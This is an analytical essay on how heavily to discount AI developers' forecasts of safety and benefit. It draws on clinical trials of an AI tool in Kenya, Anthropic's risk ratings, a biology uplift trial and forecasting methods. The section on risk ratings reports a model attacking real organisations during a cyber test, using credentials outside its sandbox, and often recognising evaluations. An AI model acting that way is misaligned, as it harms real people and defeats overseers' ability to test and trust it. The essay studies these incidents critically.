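| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval |
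|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22–41% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 1–19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% |

These results cover the weeks from March onwards. In the first month, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, so treatment errors fell by only 4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Penda's managers then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic and told clinicians how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. RAND did not define its "appropriate changes", but Korom and colleagues described what Penda did, so another clinic could copy it or decide that it was too much work.

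The study did not show that patients did better with the AI. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the other patients said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors who rated the records and took part in the analysis. Ten of the 18 researchers worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. Penda's random assignment and the blind ratings limited how much either company could influence the result, but the choice of measure may have favored the tool. The doctors rated visits from the notes alone. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end, the notes of clinicians who used it were about a fifth longer than those of colleagues who didn't. Some of the "errors" it prevented may have been gaps in the notes, where clinicians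 would have asked a question without writing down the answer. The doctors also agreed with one another only moderately better than chance about whether a visit contained an error.

Korom and colleagues forecast that if every Penda clinician had the tool, it would avert diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000. They multiplied the reductions by 400,000 annual visits, which seems to be every visit to Penda, since the clinics recorded 87,931 in the 79 days of the study. But the study left out about 36% of those visits because they were of an unsuitable type or the patient never saw a clinical officer. Many of these patients had come only to buy medicine or have a laboratory test, and clinicians do not usually write notes for such visits. The effectiveness figure may be sound, but the forecast applied it to a population more than 50% too large. Without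 the excluded visits, the forecast drops to roughly 14,000 visits with diagnostic errors averted and 18,000 with treatment errors averted.

### The randomised trial that followed

A second group of researchers began recruiting patients at Penda four days after the first study ended. PATH (2025), a global health organisation, had announced the trial in March as a test of whether the tool could reduce missed diagnoses and spare patients repeat visits. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

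Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. These raw figures are slightly misleading because one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause up to one additional failure.

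The trial did confirm that the tool improved clinicians' records. Experts reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds that a treatment plan was appropriate were 1.7 times as high with AI Consult as without it. The same ratio calculated from the error rates in OpenAI's study is about 1.3. The two panels used different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that OpenAI's involvement inflated its study's result.

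Better records may not make patients healthier, because most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover anyway. The first study's figures imply that doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, but only 4.3% of the patients from those visits who answered the follow-up call were not feeling better. Most of the errors therefore did no harm that a patient would notice within days. Some may matter later, such as an unnecessary antibiotic or untreated high blood pressure. The trial found that spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the model, which cost $0.04 per patient to run, but it found no improvement in the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

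Clinicians' responses also limited the benefit. The experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and disregarded it in 23%. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, so their trial shows better than the first study what a clinic would get by simply switching it on.

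The second trial was more independent than the first, though not completely. Most of the researchers worked for the University of Birmingham, PATH or research institutes in Kenya, but three were Penda employees. None listed OpenAI as an employer.

Publicity was again more favorable than the findings. Devex, a news outlet for the aid industry, recalled that the 2025 study felt like a turning point for people who had waited years for evidence on health outcomes, although the study had found no significant change in them. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* put the favorable secondary result in its headline and the main result only in the text. In a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer said she would have missed a baby's possible heart defect without the tool. Catching such cases may be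 the tool's most valuable effect, but they are too rare to show up among 10,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

AI companies often publish a "system card" describing their safety tests when they release a model. Anthropic's cards include a rating of alignment risk, the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated this risk as low for Mythos 5.2 in November.

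Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It kept the rating at "low" three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

One of those incidents took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked an earlier model, Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

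AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they trust. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported the findings in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In simulated repeats of the test, the model often wrote in its reasoning that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for concluding this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it had stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

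The incident is evidence that "very low" was overconfident, and Anthropic deserves credit for changing the rating. Nine runs in 43 is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because few customers ask it to break into a network with its safeguards off. The degree of overconfidence cannot be calculated either. Unlike Boeing's rating of the 737 MAX's software, "low" implies no failure rate, so a realisation ratio cannot be calculated from any count of incidents.

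Anthropic's own later tests suggest a large improvement. Help Net Security reports that the company put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

Outside testers have not confirmed the rating. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, which is relevant to risk but does not show whether the model will follow its developers' intentions. METR took no payment and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. METR also relied on Anthropic for some information. It disclosed all this, but Anthropic had more influence over the summary than a manufacturer has over an official air-accident report.

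### Evaluation awareness

A test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the system can distinguish between the two. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example. Their software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed the deception. Nobody has shown that Anthropic did anything similar, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from real work without anyone intending it.

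AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This can greatly weaken the evidence from safety tests. If a company runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, by the calculation used for miles driven without a death. But if the model might behave differently whenever it considers that possibility, only the other 4% of runs, or 40, show how it behaves otherwise. The limit then rises to about 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%, which is 25 times as high.

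That is the worst case, because it treats the other 960 runs as worthless. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would have. Anthropic's own figures are more informative about whether suspicion affects behavior. Its analysis of the models' internal workings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, discusses this analysis and objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

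Evaluation awareness can bias a test in either direction. If a model behaves well because it thinks it may be under observation, the test is too reassuring. In the AISI incident, however, Mythos 5 believed its targets were simulated when it attacked them, so a simulated test might make a model look more dangerous than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. Their case is strong because Mythos 5 acted on that reasoning when the people were real. Evaluation awareness is therefore a better reason to doubt a good result than a bad one.

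Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Monitoring models during real work could partly replace the evidence lost when models recognize tests. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

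### Help with laboratory biology

Tests can also exaggerate a danger. Developers and governments have worried that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested part of this concern in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

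The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

| Source of figures | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Only nine people finished, four of them with AI. The forecasters had overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help. The trial rules out the gain of 15 percentage points they had expected, but it had too few successes to rule out a doubling of the success rate (the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates with and without AI is 0.24 to 2.62).

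AI may have helped a little. People who had it were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. In a combined analysis of all the tasks, the estimated improvement was about 1.4 times, with a wide margin of error. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Earlier tests had given mixed results. In 2024 RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" on written tasks. Results in 2025 were more alarming. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and in a small trial by Anthropic, people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on written plans as people without it. Hands-on studies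 were rare, and Hong and colleagues describe those that existed, including work in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, as very small or short. A novice with good instructions can still contaminate the cells, so the models' effect on written work was, as in Kenya, a poor guide to what happened in practice.

The experts and the trial's planners, not the industry, predicted a doubling. Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Opus 4 because it could not rule out a serious risk, and such a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small.

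Two charities, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, funded the trial along with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Employees of six AI companies also helped with the design or operations. A finding that AI helps little suits companies that want fewer restrictions on their models. But the funders had no authority over the design, the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. The small number of successes is a bigger reason for caution than the funding.

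The trial also used models from 2025, which are now out of date. It can't settle whether Anthropic was right to judge, in its system card for Mythos 5.1, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 remained below its higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

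### Lawsuits over ChatGPT and the promised audits

Courts may soon examine a different kind of safety claim, the kind companies make to customers. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe conversations in which the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

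These are allegations, and individual cases can't show whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less common. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of 800 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have harmed themselves without a chatbot and others may have sought help because of one, so a fair estimate of ChatGPT's effect needs a baseline that nobody has published. To show that OpenAI misled its customers, the states need evidence of what the company said and knew, rather than this baseline. A lawsuit can force the release of internal records, as one did with the data behind the 40% claim for Tesla's Autosteer.

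OpenAI's reply is hard to test as it stands. "Industry-leading" compares its protections with those of other companies, which could all be inadequate.

Regular outside audits would not require a lawsuit. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary and were not yet due on 5 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It will be easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the value of the audit will depend on what the auditor may see and publish, and on whether the company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

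## How to calculate a discount for a developer's claim

Anyone acting on an AI developer's forecast must decide how much to discount it before the results are in. Using the same percentage for every claim, though simple, would treat driverless cars, which arrived late, the same as early mammography software, which arrived on time but found no extra cancers.

### Splitting the realisation ratio

A forecast of injuries prevented multiplies four inputs, so its realisation ratio is the product of four smaller ratios:

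realisation ratio = target ratio × effectiveness ratio × adoption ratio × use ratio

The adoption and effectiveness ratios each divide the outcome for that input alone by its forecast. KPMG's adoption ratio for British cars in 2025 is close to zero, but nobody has yet tested its assumption about effectiveness. Most American clinics bought computer-aided detection, but its effectiveness ratio was close to zero.

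Suppose a company sells an AI tool that checks prescriptions in clinics, and forecasts that in five years the tool will prevent 100,000 drug injuries a year. The company and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| Input (illustrative) | Company's figure | Corrected figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population (drug injuries a year) | 1,000,000 | 650,000 | 0.65 |
| Effectiveness when clinicians act on the warning | 40% | 18% | 0.45 |
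| Adoption in year five | 50% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Share of warnings that clinicians act on | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| Injuries prevented a year | 100,000 | 9,360 | 0.09 |

The company's target population includes injuries from medicines that people buy without seeing a clinician, which the tool can't affect. The forecast for Penda's clinics in Kenya had a similar error because it included visits that the study had left out. The company also took its effectiveness figure from an early test, overestimated how soon clinics will buy the tool, and underestimated how many warnings clinicians will dismiss.

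The same shortfall is easy to count twice. If the 18% came from a trial in which clinicians could ignore the tool, it would already reflect the warnings they ignored. Multiplying by 40% would then wrongly remove three-fifths of the remaining benefit.

### Late benefits and smaller benefits

The adoption ratio of 0.40 could mean that many clinics will never buy the tool, or only that they will buy it later. If sales are three years behind schedule, adoption will reach 50% in year eight and the tool will then prevent 23,400 injuries a year, two and a half times the corrected figure for year five.

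The difference between a late product and a less effective one matters more over a longer period. For example, two products might each be forecast to prevent 100 injuries a year from now on. One arrives five years late and then works as promised, while the other arrives on time but prevents only 50 injuries a year.

| Years from now (illustrative) | Forecast total | Five years late | Half the effect |
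|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |

After ten years both products have a realisation ratio of 0.5, so a hospital can't tell them apart by the ratio alone. It should keep its present safeguards for longer if it expects the late product, and offer a lower price or buy something else if it expects the weak one.

AI company leaders' recent forecasts of what their models could do have mostly needed a later date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Experienced forecasters, the public and AI experts all expected slower progress than occurred.

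In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress from their own organisation, the AI Futures Project. They measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that figure to about 75% in July as more data came in. At 75%, a milestone forecast for 12 months away takes 16. This was a self-assessment, but the result is similar to Todd's for company leaders.

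Both comparisons are about capabilities. The prescription tool could gain every promised ability on schedule and still prevent few injuries, so a small correction to the forecast date of a capability does not justify making only a small correction to the tool's claimed effectiveness.

### Reference-class forecasting

The 0.45 for effectiveness comes from checking how similar forecasts turned out, a method called reference-class forecasting. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued that forecasters pay too much attention to the case in front of them and too little to the results of comparable cases. For example, a builder may expect to finish on time because a strike, a late delivery and bad weather each seem unlikely, even though at least one of them will probably happen. The builder can avoid this mistake by checking how long similar buildings usually take.

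Kahneman had seen this himself while helping to write a school curriculum in Israel. Flyvbjerg (2006) reports in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* that the team members' estimates of the time they needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

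New products are hard to place in a class because they seem to have nothing in common. Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the quantity being compared, for example by using percentage cost overruns instead of costs. The realisation ratio does this for safety by measuring how much of a promised effect appeared. An analyst can then compare a sepsis alarm with an airbag, even though their benefits have no common unit.

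| Technology | Early estimate | Later result | Effectiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | 10–15% fewer accidents with injury or heavy damage | About 6% fewer | 0.4–0.6 |
| Airbags | 40% fewer deaths | 14% fewer among unbelted people | 0.35 |
| Computer-aided detection | Almost 20% more cancers found | 1% more or none | 0–0.05 |
| Epic's sepsis model | 0.26–0.33 better than chance | 0.13 better than chance | 0.4–0.5 |
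| Stability control | About 20% overall improvement | 14% (cars) to 28% (light trucks) fewer fatal crashes | About 1 |

If we take the middle of each range, the average and median are both roughly 0.45. The class mixes forecasts from different kinds of sources, since the airbag estimate came from a regulator, and regulators also tend to overestimate benefits. The stability control figure would be at most 0.5 if the early claim referred to all crashes.

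Larger reference classes also show how widely outcomes vary, so a buyer can choose how cautious to be. Flyvbjerg helped to compile such classes for Britain's Department for Transport, which has required planners to use them to raise their cost estimates since 2004. The class for roads has 172 projects. Adding 15% to a road's estimated cost gives an even chance of staying within budget, while adding 32% gives an 80% chance. For railways, the additions are 40% and 57%. For computer systems, Flyvbjerg cites a range from 10% to 200%, without probabilities.

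These corrections apply to costs. For benefits, Flyvbjerg reports that passenger numbers on new railways averaged 51.4% below forecast, a realisation ratio of 0.49. But road traffic averaged 9.5% above forecast, so a discount of half does not apply to all public works.

The method's first practical use was on a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a total cost of about £320 million, based on a £255 million base cost and a 25% allowance for contingencies and optimism. Consultants reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament applied the 57% addition for railways to the same base cost and got £400 million. They found little justification for the promoter's smaller allowance. Edinburgh opened a shortened route in 2014, years late and far over budget.

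Promoters naturally say that their project is better than earlier ones. Flyvbjerg accepts a smaller correction only if they have evidence that they forecast significantly better than their predecessors did. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) similarly asks that any reduction in the correction pass "a critical test of objectivity". An AI developer could meet this standard by showing that outsiders had confirmed its past forecasts. Having a better model than its competitors would not be enough, because the quality of a model doesn't show how well the company forecasts.

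A known discount can also encourage exaggeration. If a health ministry halves every claim, a company can double its next one. Flyvbjerg thinks forecasters who are honestly optimistic will welcome the method, while those who deliberately mislead will resist it. For the second group, Flyvbjerg recommends outside review, penalties and making forecasters bear the risk of being wrong. A buyer could apply the last idea by paying for the prescription tool according to the injuries it prevents.

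### Weighing the discount against new evidence

A reference class ignores whatever is special about the product. Kahneman and Tversky bring that information back with a formula:

estimate = class average + ρ × (forecast − class average)

ρ (rho) is the correlation between past forecasts and outcomes. It is 0 if forecasts of this kind are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. In their example, a publisher expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, while similar novels average 4,000. The publisher could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which gives an estimated ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

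They concede that this procedure will hardly ever predict an exceptional success, but reply that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others exceptional. They also acknowledge that nobody had systematically tested the procedure.

The same kind of average can combine the discounted claim with a new study:

estimate = w × study result + (1 − w) × discounted claim

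The weight w depends on how uncertain each figure is. If s is the standard deviation of the discounted claim and e is that of the study, then w = s² ÷ (s² + e²). The five ratios in the reference class have a standard deviation of about 0.35. For a claim of 40%, that is 14 percentage points, so the starting estimate for the prescription tool is 18%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one-in-ten chance that the tool does net harm. Simply multiplying the claim by 0.45 can't show this risk, because the result of discounting a positive claim this way is always positive.

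| New evidence (illustrative) | Study result | Uncertainty (points) | Weight | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 18% |
| Small independent trial | 36% | 14 | 0.50 | 27% |
| Large trial run by the company | 24%, after reduction from 36% | 10 | 0.66 | 22% |
| Large independent trial | 36% | 3 | 0.96 | 35% |
| Large independent trial, poor result | 10% | 3 | 0.96 | 10% |

A large independent trial almost eliminates the discount, whether its result is good or bad. Once such a trial exists, people who still cite the record of airbags against the tool give the old evidence too much weight.

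The company's own trial counts for less than an independent trial with as many patients. In the table, its result is divided by 1.5, a correction within the range of gaps between sponsored and independent studies. Its uncertainty is also larger, because the right correction for this company could be larger or smaller. Recruiting more patients would reduce the effect of chance but not this uncertainty about bias.

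A trial should affect only the inputs it measured. A trial that finds 35% fewer injuries in clinics that have the tool does not show that more clinics will buy it. If a trial measured only whether records improved, as with the strongest results from Kenya, it should change the injury estimate much less than a trial that measured injuries would.

### Claims that a risk is low

Discounting a claim of very low risk by a half or even nine-tenths achieves little. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, multiplying it by ten gives one in 100 million, which still sounds like nothing. The greater danger is that the reasoning behind the number is wrong. The philosophers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a formula for this:

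total risk = risk if the assessment is sound × chance that it is sound + risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed

In their example, a report gives a risk of one in a billion, and its argument looks very solid. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe if it does, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total is then about a thousand times the report's figure.

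One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report contains a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though mostly in rounding and copying.

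A forecast can be flawed in three ways. The calculation can contain a slip, as when a Mars probe was lost because one program used imperial units and another used metric. The theory behind the calculation can be wrong. Or the theory can be right but the model of the particular situation wrong, as with Boeing's assumption about how 737 MAX pilots would react.

An AI developer's claim might work out as follows, again with invented numbers. The developer's tests imply a 1 in 100,000 chance a year that its model causes a catastrophe. An outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests are misleading, perhaps because the model recognises them, and that the yearly risk would then be 1%:

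0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001009

The total is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. The possibility that the tests are misleading accounts for 99% of it. If the developer improved its figure tenfold using the same tests, the total would fall by less than 1%. Halving the chance that the tests are misleading would cut the total almost in half. A company in this position should spend its next month checking the tests instead of running more of them.

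Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in an argument could also mean that an ordinary risk is lower than stated, but a stated risk below one in a billion leaves hardly any room for the true risk to be lower. They also argue that a second, independent argument helps by reducing the chance that both are flawed. If two assessments each have a 10% chance of being misleading and their flaws are unrelated, both mislead only 1% of the time, and the total in the example drops to about 1 in 9,000. An auditor who reruns the developer's tests provides much less reassurance, since a model that recognises the tests will probably do so both times.

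The formula has its own weakness, because critics can produce any total they like by raising the risk they assume for a flawed assessment. Imagining a terrible enough outcome would rule out almost anything, an objection philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". It adds that engineers often have to work with rough, contested probabilities, as they did before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. This is a fair defence of using rough numbers for catastrophic risks, but critics should still have to explain theirs. The formula adds little for common harms such as bad medical advice, where it is better to count the harms.

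Developers would help by publishing a number instead of a rating such as Anthropic's "low".

### A small and selective set of cases

Five technologies make a weak reference class, especially compared with 172 roads. People also remember some of them because they went wrong, whereas a modest alarm that worked as promised in a few hundred hospitals would have attracted no congressional inquiry and perhaps no published study. But the sample also omits products that companies abandoned before anyone could test them, like the 40% of curriculum teams that gave up.

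The average ratio depends on which cases are included. Leaving out computer-aided detection raises it to 0.57, and leaving out stability control lowers it to 0.33. The starting estimate for the prescription tool could therefore reasonably be anywhere from 13% to 23%. After the large independent trial, this ten-point difference changes the final estimate by less than half a point. The selection of cases matters most for claims without good evidence, for which only a wide range is justified.

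### Whether slow adoption carries over to AI

The record of cars may be a poor guide to how fast AI spreads, because replacing a fleet of cars takes many years, while a clinic can start using a chatbot within a day.

US Census surveys show fast growth in business use of AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses in September 2023, and about 10% in late 2025, said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The figure rose to about 18% when the Census Bureau broadened the question to any business function. On the broader question, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that, among businesses generally, more than half were paying for an AI product or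 service in September.

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's summary of the Census data, shows that the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, above the 24.6% for all businesses. However, a clinic that uses AI only to write letters would count as a user.

Adoption of AI and time spent using it need separate ratios. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. A forecaster who treated the 69% as a measure of benefit would have greatly overestimated it.

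Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this gap to persist. They think AI's abilities will keep improving quickly and that it will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. Their main example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They ask how to make drug testing faster rather than dismissing forecasts of cures.

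The AI Futures Project makes the opposing case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan that used Epic's sepsis model as evidence that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the speed, not the most cautious hospitals, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. It also expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and eventually to help overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

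The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument about how quickly people adopt software. For a chatbot or a prescription checker, AI's own adoption figures are a better reference class than cars. But we can't conclude from the doctors' enthusiasm that their patients did better, and clinicians in the Kenyan trial seldom followed the tool's warnings in full. The older record still applies to benefits that depend on a clinical trial, new equipment or a new law. Even with very capable AI, researchers would have to wait five years to measure five-year survival, unless regulators accept another kind of evidence.

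Forecasts of capability need a much smaller discount, and sometimes none. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, recalls that betting markets expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in 2035, and that one leading mathematician thought it would take until at least 2050, but a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved it within weeks. Mollick also describes companies in which a few teams of two or three people became ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, while the company as a whole struggles to benefit. This supports a large discount on forecasts of what organisations will gain from AI.

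### The cost of discounting too heavily

An excessive discount can lead to deaths if it keeps a good product off the market. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises the best-known argument for this, a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves called *The Enemy of Good*. They compared two policies for driverless cars in the United States. Under the first, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. Under the second, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

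Waiting therefore results in 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about sales, travel and improvement, and waiting never saved more lives in the long run. Early deployment does better partly because they assumed that cars improve faster the more they drive.

The RAND study is itself a modelled forecast, a kind that has usually been too high, and it got the date of the first sales wrong. RAND paid for the work from donations and its own income, but disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company. Yet a discount hardly weakens the argument, because halving both totals would still leave 260,000 lives lost by waiting.

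The argument is weaker on whether a regulator could know that a car was 10% safer. RAND admitted that there was no accepted way to establish this before wide use. Proving even a 20% reduction in deaths would take billions of miles of driving, and a car that its maker claims is 10% safer could easily be slightly worse than a human driver. Approving that car early would lead to additional deaths until it improved.

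For some companies, there is now enough evidence to settle the question. The independent study of Waymo's crashes found a reduction far beyond the 10% threshold. Kapoor and colleagues criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than humans. Their criticism is fair when people resist Waymo in the cities it has served for years, but not when they resist a company that withholds its mileage.

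Discounting too little carries a risk that the 1.1 million figure does not include. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and something similar later happened to one company, Cruise, after its 2023 crash. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.
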